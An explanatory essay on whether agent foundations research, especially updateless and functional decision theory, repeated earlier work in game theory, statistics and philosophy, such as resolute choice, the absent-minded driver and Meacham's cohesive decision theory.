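# Has agent foundations research reinvented existing academic results?

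## What agent foundations research is and what it is accused of

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers try to describe mathematically what it means for something to be an agent with goals and beliefs, how an agent should make decisions, and how it can reason about itself or about agents more capable than itself. They mostly study idealized agents through definitions and theorems, and seldom run experiments. The research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit. Most of it has appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research.

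In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says he wants a definition of "agent" that would let people answer questions about powerful AI, as Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies and the Church–Turing thesis did for computers. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. Altair concedes that the field does not have such a definition of "agent" yet. The case for theory over trial and error is that people may get only one chance to build powerful AI safely.

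### Three eras at MIRI

Scott Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI until 2024, divides the institute's work on agents into three eras and names each after a researcher: Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001–2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014–2016) and Garrabrant himself (from 2017). Almost all the people changed at each transition, but Garrabrant thinks all three groups wanted roughly the same thing, a theory of agency in general.

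Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, its staff worked mostly on building a community concerned with clear thinking and existential risk. Yudkowsky's best-known writing from those years is the Sequences, a long series of essays on probability, bias, physics and philosophy.

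The Fallenstein era gave the field its programme and its name. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced an agenda with six supporting papers. In July 2016 the institute retitled the agenda, putting the words "Agent Foundations" at the front, to tell it apart from a second agenda on machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained the concentration on theory by how little anyone knew about the design of the systems in question. Under the heading of highly reliable agent designs Soares and Fallenstein listed four problems:

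- realistic world-models: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent;
- decision theory: how it should choose;
- logical uncertainty: what probability it should give to a mathematical statement that it has neither proved nor refuted;
- Vingean reflection: how it can trust the reasoning of a more capable agent that it cannot simulate.

The institute soon took up other research alongside this programme. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of the researchers' time would go to the machine learning agenda, and in 2017 the institute moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy line of research. A small group around Garrabrant continued the agent foundations work, moving from self-reference to agents embedded in their surroundings, and then to abstraction. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had an average of four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over about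 a decade.

MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of June that year. AI capabilities had advanced so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been without a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding.

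From then until at least the start of 2026, the field consisted mostly of independent researchers and small groups. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists ten outputs for the year under agent foundations, ten under natural abstractions (a theory of concepts), six under the learning-theoretic agenda and four under tiling agents (agents that build or become other agents). It lists 44 under sparse coding, a technique for interpreting the internals of neural networks. The counts are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the difference in scale is clear.

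### The theory of choice it starts from

Nearly everything in the field builds on, or reacts against, the standard theory of rational choice. *Utility* is a number that records how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function.

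Suppose a walker gives rain a probability of 0.3 before looking at any evidence. This is the walker's *prior*. Carrying an umbrella has utility 8 in any weather, staying dry without one has utility 10, and getting soaked has utility 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is less than 8, so the walker should carry it. The walker then checks a barometer and sees that it reads "high", as it does on 90 per cent of dry days and 20 per cent of rainy ones. *Updating* means replacing the prior with the probability given the evidence. Bayes' rule gives this as 0.3 × 0.2 divided by (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.09. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of about 9.1, so the walker should leave it.

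Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Difficulties arise when the state of the world depends on a forecast of the agent's own choice, as in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

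*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is strong evidence that it is full. If utility is measured in dollars, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An agent following EDT therefore takes one box, and would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

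*Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act only by what it causes. The agent's choice cannot change whether the money is already in the box. Let q be the probability that the box is full. Taking only that box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes and, if the predictor is reliable, usually gets only $1,000.

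EDT also has trouble with a case in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer without causing it, so EDT seems to forbid a harmless pleasure. (Its defenders reply that an agent who already feels the craving gets no further evidence of the gene from choosing to smoke.) Many in agent foundations wanted a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and still permits smoking in this case. Newcomb's problem had practical importance for them because a predictor with a copy of an AI system's code could run it to see what it does.

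The later cases also rely on *formal proof*. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check every step. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by one of the rules. The system is *consistent* if it contains no proof of a contradiction. Much early work at MIRI concerned imaginary agents that act only once they have found a proof that the act is good. Garrabrant says researchers studied such agents because they were easy to prove things about, not to predict what real AI would look like.

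### Three strengths of one charge

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists logical and updateless decision theory, embedded agency, bounded rationality and Bayesian inference as example topics for agent foundations. The first two names come from MIRI's circle. "Bounded rationality" is the economist Herbert Simon's phrase from the 1950s, and Bayesian inference dates from the eighteenth century. A field with these topics was likely to be accused of repeating earlier work, but people who make the accusation mean different things by it.

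The weak form of the charge is that agent foundations researchers failed to cite older work on the same subject. Muehlhauser (2012) made this charge early, while running the institute, in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, which matched Yudkowsky's essays to the professional literature. Muehlhauser noted that one essay, on what makes a good explanation, covers much of the same material as Bayesian epistemology, which already had its own textbooks. Muehlhauser attributed the missing references to Yudkowsky's style and preference for working out philosophy alone, and expected some readers to overrate the essays' originality as a result. In the discussion that followed, Muehlhauser denied that the essays' arguments and exact conclusions were mostly the same as those in the earlier work.

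The middle form is that effort was wasted because researchers spent months or years on what they could have looked up. Stephen Casper accused neighbouring AI safety research of reinvention in 2023. For a team of about four, pursuing the wrong line of research would be a serious setback. The strong form is that the researchers found nothing new. Critics more often say this about a single theory than about the whole field. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, for instance, refereed a paper on functional decision theory and named earlier theories close to it.

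Each of these claims needs its own evidence. To support the weak form, a critic needs little more than the older work and the newer bibliography. Even here a sweeping verdict would be unsafe, since Soares and Fallenstein's agenda came with an annotated bibliography of recent research in each area. To show waste, a critic must also show that the older work answered the question the newer researchers were asking, that they could have found it, and that reading it would probably have saved them time. To support the strong form, a critic must compare definitions and theorems one by one, not just show that the topic was old. A single theorem missing from the older literature refutes the strong form for that case.

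Two other complaints are often made alongside this one and are easily confused with it. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the team because they thought time was short, which has no bearing on whether its results were new. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, argues in *The Plan* that MIRI's researchers didn't ask quite the right questions. He thinks they should have studied agents in general, including bacteria and markets, rather than how to build an AI with provable guarantees. Their results could still be original even if he is right. Praise for the team's influence doesn't establish originality either, since borrowed ideas can also be influential. For example, a MIRI employee, giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, called the team's work a "slam dunk" at the time and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

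### Tai's model

The best-known recent rediscovery comes from medicine. *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance* (Tai, 1994) presented "Tai's model" for measuring how much a patient's blood sugar rises after a dose of glucose. The method cuts the area under the blood sugar curve into narrow strips, treats each strip as a rectangle with a triangle on top, and adds up the areas. For two readings y₁ and y₂ taken a time h apart, the rectangle has area h·y₁ and the triangle ½h·(y₂ − y₁). Their sum, ½h·(y₁ + y₂), is the trapezoidal rule, which is taught in first-year calculus and which Babylonian astronomers were using before 50 BCE.

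Several scholars wrote to the journal to say so. Tai replied that the method came from a session with a statistical adviser in 1981, and that colleagues who already used "Tai's formula" had wanted something to cite. The weak charge clearly holds against the paper, and the strong charge holds at least against its method.

It is harder to show that the duplication was wasteful. Cook (2010), in *You can be a hero with a simple idea*, pointed out that other researchers had already cited Tai's paper 75 times, and argued that it must have met a need among doctors who knew no more calculus than Tai. By March 2025 the count had passed 500. Tai also reported that other widely used formulas gave badly wrong areas, so some readers probably did get better numbers. The mathematicians Stephan Garcia and Steven Miller still objected that every calculus book already presents the rule in a form that anyone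 can apply. They are right about the books, but the doctors were not reading them. Cook's argument supports publishing a one-page note that named the rule and recommended it, which would have met the same need without claiming a discovery.

### A yardstick for the cases

Tai's paper is an easy case because one line of algebra turns the new method into the old one. Cases in agent foundations are rarely this clear, and "reinvented" is too imprecise a word for work that falls between a copy and an original. New work can relate to older work in any of five ways.

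| Relation | An example from elsewhere | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| The same result | Tai's model and the trapezoidal rule | At most the presentation |
| The same mathematical object, put to a new use | Werner Heisenberg's quantum mechanics of 1925, in which Max Born recognized the multiplication of matrices | The application and what follows from it |
| Old ideas in a new combination | Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that joins Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction to expected utility | The joining, and any theorems about the whole |
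| The same question by another method | The 1949 proofs of the prime number theorem, which avoid the complex analysis of the 1896 proofs | The method, and sometimes the answer |
| Only a surface likeness | "Agent" as an ideal reasoner, and "agent" as one of many small moving things in a simulation | Potentially everything |

To classify a case, a reader can replace each new term with its nearest older counterpart and check whether the definitions and theorems match. If both match, the result is the same. If the definitions match but are used to prove different theorems or applied to another subject, the newer work puts an old concept to a new use. If the definitions don't match, the two works may still share a question, or only a word. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of judgement, and a single piece of work can repeat one older source while only resembling another.

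Whether the researchers cited the earlier work is a separate test from the first, and work can pass one and fail the other. Heisenberg did not know about matrices in 1925 and so could not credit the mathematicians who had developed them, but his physics was new. A good textbook has full references and no new results. Reinvention requires both that the result already existed and that the later author did not take it from the earlier source. A missing citation is evidence for the second condition but does not prove it, because people also leave out sources they have read. Adding a reference after a reader points out the older work corrects the record, but the work was still a reinvention.

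## Updateless decision theory and earlier theories of sticking to a plan

According to updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should choose the complete plan, or *policy*, that looks best from its prior, and follow it whatever it learns later. Philosophers and economists had already been arguing for decades about when to stick to a plan, so UDT is a natural first case to examine.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had earlier designed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, posted the idea on LessWrong in August 2009. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives an input X, containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Every program that runs S on X gets the same output, so choosing an output amounts to choosing how all those programs continue. Dai treated the physical universe as one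 such program. S has a list of relevant programs and a utility function over the ways they might run. It estimates how the programs would run for each possible output and returns the output with the highest expected utility. S uses X only to identify which choice it is making and never updates its prior.

This first version chose one output at a time, and in February 2010 Dai published a case that it gets wrong. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Since both run the same program, neither can find a reason to take A that the other would not find too. Dai's repair was to compare complete policies. "Copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B" earns each copy $10, and "both take A" earns nothing. Both copies can compute the same winning policy, breaking the tie with its mirror image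 by the same rule, and each then acts on its own part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the repaired version as a formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is one possible history of the programs, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best f before looking at its input, then does what f prescribes for that input.

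### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent is hearing about the game for the first time.

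Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. An agent following UDT still pays, but agents following EDT or CDT update on the coin first, see that they can no longer win the $10,000, and refuse. If the predictor is right with probability a, the expected value of paying, judged before the toss, exceeds that of refusing by $5,000 × (2a − 1) − $50, which is positive for any accuracy above 50.5 per cent.

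The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* bases its case for UDT on *dynamic inconsistency*, which means planning one thing and later preferring another. Followers of CDT and EDT would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, yet they refuse when the time comes. An AI with this inconsistency has an incentive to rewrite itself, which the entry treats as risky.

In most situations, planning ahead and updating lead to the same acts. The walker who consults a barometer before deciding about an umbrella can choose a policy in advance. "Leave it if the reading is high, carry it if the reading is low" is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.31 × 8 = 8.78, more than any other policy. Updating on the actual reading gives the same advice. The reason is that the value of a policy splits into one term for each observation x:

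EU(f) = Σ P(x) × EU(f(x) given x)

Each term depends only on what the policy prescribes for that observation, so the best policy makes the best choice for each observation. Dai gave a similar example, in which an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn and UDT reproduces the ordinary Bayesian forecasts. In counterfactual mugging, we cannot split up the value this way, because what happens on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails.

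### Plans in game theory and statistics

The idea of choosing a complete policy at the outset is much older than UDT. In the 1920s John von Neumann defined a *strategy* in a game as a plan that specifies a move for every situation the player might face. A game in *normal form* is a table of such strategies and their payoffs. Each player picks one strategy before play begins and then follows it. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of statistics on the same idea. Before seeing any data, Wald's statistician chooses a *decision function*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible sample, based on its average loss. If the statistician also has a prior over the states of the world, this is the ex ante calculation that Dai's agent performs.

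Game theorists and statisticians had little reason to ask whether an agent should follow its plan after learning something that counts against it. In Wald's problems, the state of the world does not depend on which rule the statistician adopts. The value of a rule is therefore a sum of separate terms, one for each possible observation, as it is for the walker, and a Bayesian can choose the whole rule in advance or wait for the data, with the same result. Judged by definitions and theorems, a UDT policy is Wald's decision function with a new application, to worlds that contain predictors of the agent's own rule.

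The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that a person's later preferences can conflict with their earlier plans. Suppose someone values a reward due in t days at its amount divided by 1 + t. Today, they prefer $110 in eleven days (valued at 9.17) to $100 in ten days (valued at 9.09). On the tenth day, they prefer $100 at once (valued at 100) to $110 the next day (valued at 55). Strotz thought such a person should either find a way to bind their later self or choose the best plan that their later self will follow. UDT addresses the same conflict between earlier plans and later choices, but in Strotz's case the conflict comes from tastes that change over time, and discounting exponentially at a constant rate removes it. Exponential discounting doesn't remove the conflict in counterfactual mugging, where the agent wants money just as much after the coin toss as before. Strotz also didn't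 argue that the later self should defer to the earlier one.

### Resolute choice and the keeping of intentions

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for something like this in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which distinguishes three ways of handling a sequence of choices. A *myopic* agent adopts whichever plan looks best and abandons it when something else looks better. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices, rules out any plan it would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A *resolute* agent adopts the best plan and carries it out.

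The three differ on counterfactual mugging if the agent knows the rules before the toss and can spend $10 on a contract that forces it to pay if the coin lands tails.

| Agent | Before the toss | After tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to pay, so sees no need for the contract | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees refusing, so buys the contract | Pays because it must | $4,940 |
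| Resolute | Plans to pay and needs no contract | Pays | $4,950 |

Without a contract on offer, the sophisticated agent plans to refuse, refuses, and gets nothing. Sylvester Kollin, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong as SMK, pointed out that this agent is still dynamically consistent, since it does what it planned. Consistency alone therefore does not favour paying. To complete the wiki's argument, a defender of UDT has to add the premise that giving up $4,950 of ex ante value is itself a fault.

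A resolute agent behaves much like one following UDT, but the theories differ in two ways. First, resolute choice doesn't require an agent to rank plans by expected utility, because McClennen was chiefly defending people whose preferences violate the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, against the charge that a series of tempting trades could ruin them. Kollin thinks it requires only that an agent's preferences among plans match its preferences in the normal-form version of the problem and stay the same throughout. Second, a resolute agent keeps to a plan it has made. In Nesov's version of the mugging, the agent had never heard of the game, so it has no plan to keep. Under UDT it should still pay, because the best plan would have prescribed paying. Kollin finds McClennen's presentation unclear at times, and notes that resoluteness sometimes seems to mean an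 ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to the earlier stages of a problem. The second reading is closer to UDT.

David Gauthier, also a philosopher, tried to explain why it could be rational to carry out an intention when you have nothing more to gain from it. The usual illustration is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. The billionaire pays in the morning, so by the afternoon you would already have the money and have no reason to drink. If you foresee this tonight, you can't really intend to drink the toxin, so you don't get the money.

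In 1984, writing about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier held that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to act on it, even if that means retaliating after a threat has failed. Ten years later, in "Assure and Threaten", Gauthier held that an agent should carry out an intention only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never formed the intention. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a bad day are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat fails it. Paying after tails also fails, since an agent that had never been disposed to pay would still have its $100. UDT is thus close to Gauthier's 1984 position and conflicts with the 1994 one, which already provided an argument against paying.

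### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists ran into a version of the same conflict in the 1990s. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) described a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one, so he must plan to do the same thing at both.

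If he may not randomize, his best plan is to continue at every exit, which gives a payoff of 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The trouble starts when he reaches an exit. Over many trips with p = 2/3, three in every five of the exits he comes to are first exits. He should therefore give a probability of 0.6 to being at the first one. Suppose he now reconsiders p for this exit and any later one. The new plan is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit and 4 − 3p if he is at the second:

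0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The value is highest at p = 1/3. He wants to change his plan even though his tastes haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that there was no paradox. They accepted that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when at an exit, but denied that these conflict. On their analysis, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Continuing gets him 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

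Dai (2009) discussed both papers in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, about five weeks after proposing UDT. Dai noted that UDT amounts to the planning solution in this problem, and asked why the economists had not simply told the driver to recompute the plan at each exit and follow it. Dai listed possible reasons, including that the solution might be too obvious to publish, that it does not use the probability of being at the first exit, and that the economists were thinking about people rather than AIs that can rewrite themselves.

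Piccione and Rubinstein had set out the reasoning behind that solution. They called it a minimal principle of rationality that someone who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again when acting, unless information or preferences have changed. They presented this principle as one side of a conflict that they left open. It covers the driver, who learns nothing on the road, but not the agent in counterfactual mugging, who has learned how the coin fell. UDT drops the exception for new information, which is a real extension of the principle but also the part people find hardest to accept.

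The same literature contains a close parallel to Dai's two copies. Piccione and Rubinstein mention John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the forgetful decision-maker is an organization whose many members share the same interests and act on one set of instructions. An organization could easily tell member 1 to take A and member 2 to take B, but Dai's copies have no central body to instruct them, so each must work out the instructions for itself.

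More recently, the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied games of imperfect recall in general. They ask which combinations of a decision theory and a rule for forming beliefs about one's own location would let an agent endorse, at each decision, the policy that was best in advance. The driver's two equal sums of 1.6 are an example, since they combine causal reasoning with a belief of 0.6. If such a combination always exists, an agent can update and still stay acceptably close to its plan. As Dai noted, every planning-optimal choice passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test when randomizing is allowed, but some choices pass the test without being the best plan.

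### Cohesive decision theory

The closest precedent is by the philosopher Christopher Meacham. His *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) starts from a puzzle about Eve and an apple. Satan cuts the apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking each one makes her slightly better off, so under standard decision theory she takes every piece and ends up with a utility of −9.

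Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, did not blame decision theory. Eve's trouble, they thought, was only that she could not bind herself to stop. Meacham answered that this amounts to pointing out that she would do well in some other situation. As a counterexample to the idea that every rule leads agents like her to disaster, Meacham constructed one that doesn't. The agent performs the act that she would have wanted to bind herself to. Formally, she follows the plan with the highest *cohesive expected utility*:

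CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

This has the same form as McAllister's formula, and the terms can be matched one by one.

| Role | Meacham | McAllister's statement of UDT |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | CS, a "comprehensive strategy" that assigns an act to every decision problem | f, a mapping that assigns an output to every input |
| What might happen | w, a possible world | E, a history of the programs |
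| Its probability, given the plan | ic(w : CS), from the agent's initial credences | M(f, E), from a "mathematical intuition" |
| Its value | iu(w), the agent's initial utility | U(E) |

The two theories differ in substance only in their probabilities. Meacham offers an evidential and a causal version, which differ as EDT and CDT do. An agent following the evidential version pays in counterfactual mugging. An agent following the causal version can refuse if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because nothing the agent does could then influence the forecast. In Dai's theory, M instead depends on what follows logically from the agent's program returning one output rather than another, including in any copy or simulation that a predictor runs. Meacham's theory has nothing corresponding to this logical view of the agent.

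In a long footnote, Meacham discusses several questions that also arise for UDT. Unlike McClennen's agents, Meacham's need no willpower or earlier commitment. Meacham considers whose initial credences the theory should use, finds the agent's first ones an arbitrary choice, and prefers the credences that the agent ought to have with no evidence. Meacham also extends the theory from one agent at different times to different agents, with every possible agent following the strategy it has in the best overall assignment of strategies. Dai encountered a similar problem in February 2010, and doubted that logical correlation alone could produce fair cooperation between agents with different programs and preferences.

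The dates largely rule out borrowing between Meacham and Dai in either direction. The journal received Meacham's paper in 2008 and published it in 2010. Meacham's draft is dated 20 May 2009, twelve weeks before Dai's post. Dai could not have read the theory in a journal in 2009, so the overlap is best described as near-simultaneous discovery. McClennen's book, however, had been in print for nineteen years by then.

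### The exchange between Dai and two critics

LessWrong users discussed UDT's precedents in 2023. Dai had written in a post that it was curious that no academic had taken up or rediscovered UDT, and asked, "Clearly academia has some blind spots, but how big?" Kollin replied that UDT was not rigorous enough for philosophers to discuss and that nobody had published a paper on it. Kollin was also unsure how UDT differed from the theories of McClennen and Meacham. Sami Petersen, another commenter with a background in academic decision theory, asked in return how big LessWrong's blind spots were, and noted that resolute choice appears in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s introductory article on dynamic choice.

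Kollin quoted the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said on a podcast that advocates of the new theories had not written them up as precisely as CDT and EDT are in the literature, and that it was unclear whether the new theories amounted to a real competitor or "just some intriguing ideas". Dai largely accepted the complaint. Neither Dai nor anyone else had found a rigorous formulation without serious open problems, and Dai now regarded UDT as a promising direction more than a finished theory. McAllister's formula illustrates the difficulty. It is exact except that nobody has said how to compute M, which requires probabilities for what would follow if a fixed program returned something that it may not in fact return. Meacham's formula avoids this gap by taking its probabilities from existing theories.

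Dai also conceded that cohesive decision theory seemed equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT, and said that he had probably come across the papers by Meacham and others before and forgotten them. When another commenter called Meacham's theory basically the original UDT, Dai objected that it lacked the logical view of the agent. Dai's main defence was that the separate ideas existed in academia but nobody there had combined them into one theory. Dai had also assumed that the researchers who later published functional decision theory, a related theory, would have said so if they had found a close match in the literature. They did cite Meacham's paper, and the philosopher Preston Greene described their theory in 2018 as an improvement on Meacham's.

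Petersen and Kollin have the stronger case about citation. Dai's 2009 post does not mention McClennen, Gauthier or any other philosopher of planning, though an encyclopedia would have led him to them. The charge of wasted effort is weaker. Dai wondered whether philosophers had foreseen the problems that LessWrong's researchers gradually found in UDT, and asked Kollin whether the same things puzzled them. Kollin didn't think so. If Kollin is right, reading McClennen in 2009 would have kept Dai from claiming some ideas as new, but it would have made little of the later work unnecessary. The strongest charge, that UDT contains nothing new, is true of the updateless half of the theory. Whether it is true of the rest depends on whether anyone had earlier treated the agent as a computation that may run in many places.

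### Whether the objections to resolute choice apply to UDT

According to Kollin, most philosophers think resolute choice is irrational or makes no sense, at least as a rule for choosing by preference. One objection is that a past decision gives you no additional reason to act. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, describes a view on which your reason to refuel a mower consists entirely of wanting to mow the lawn and believing that this requires fuel, so having decided yesterday to refuel adds nothing. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that decisions nevertheless seem to have rational authority over later conduct, which is different from physical force. A defender of resolute choice has to explain where that authority comes from.

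UDT avoids this demand because its agent need not have decided anything beforehand, but it faces a harder one. A resolute agent at least chose its plan, whereas an agent that follows UDT pays $100 based on odds that it knows are out of date. Defending cohesive decision theory, Meacham replied to the complaint that such an agent is unreasonable. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences, Meacham argued, the complaint assumes the point in dispute, and if it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already reasonable. The reply is fair but only produces a stalemate, which Meacham proposed to settle by seeing which theory gives more intuitive answers in particular cases.

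Some cases count against the theory. Meacham admitted that the evidential version has an agent leave $1,000 behind in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Under the theory, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar should also go there for the evening, planning not to drink, even though she expects to drink once she arrives. This is poor advice for a person. It matters less for a program that reliably does what it has computed, and a designer who expects malfunctions can include them in the program's model of the world.

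Dai suspects that the deeper disagreement is about what the agent values. UDT assigns utility to whole histories of the world, so an agent that sees tails still cares about the branch where the coin landed heads. People seem to have *indexical* values, which means that they care especially about themselves in the situation they are actually in. Someone who cares only about the person holding the $100 has no reason to pay. Dai built the opposite assumption into UDT without fully intending to, and does not know how to remove it while keeping the theory's advantages. Dai is unsure whether a human should pay, but is more confident that people should build AIs that do, which is a separate question from whether paying is rational.

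Researchers in agent foundations have kept working on UDT. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) sketches conditions under which agents using several versions of it would preserve their own properties over time instead of rewriting themselves. This turns the wiki's informal worry about self-modification into a subject for theorems. *Coherent Care* (Demski 2026) argues for UDT to friends who remained unconvinced, but denies that it is the perfect decision theory. One reader replied that, in the transparent-boxes problem, an agent that sees both boxes full should take one, but an agent that sees the large box empty should obviously take both. This is a complete policy, since it specifies an action for each thing the agent might see. The reader had therefore already accepted that the agent should choose a policy, and was disputing which one is best.

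## Functional decision theory and the earlier theories its referee named

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the agent as a computation that may run in several places, which is the half of UDT that the philosophers of planning did not have. In 2017 MIRI described FDT as a generalization of UDT and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which MIRI thought was wrong to update on observations. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) is the longest account of FDT written for academic readers. A philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal later published the main complaints, one of which was that it should have discussed two earlier theories.

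### How FDT evaluates an act

A CDT agent asks what would happen if it performed a given act, while an FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision function returned that act. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function both *subjunctively depend* on it. FDT ignores coincidental correlations, such as both calculators being pink. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent resembles the second calculator.

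The formal version uses a graph in which arrows run from each variable to whatever depends on it. An operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x, recomputes everything downstream of X, and leaves the rest alone. The two theories then differ in where they apply it:

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

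FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is utility, x is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities and G is its graph. In CDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so supposing a different act doesn't change what is in the boxes. In FDT's graph, arrows run from the decision function to both the act and the prediction, so supposing a different output changes both. Like UDT, FDT uses x only to pick out which output the agent is choosing.

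This second difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. It is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million, and both boxes otherwise, can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

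An agent that always takes both can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

When they can see the million, followers of CDT and EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000. It reasons that the predictor examined the same computation it is now running, and that the large box would probably be empty if that computation returned "both". The policy of leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million has the higher expected payoff if the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent.

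Many people find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. In Parfit's case, a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. Plenty of people who would take both boxes think the traveller should pay.

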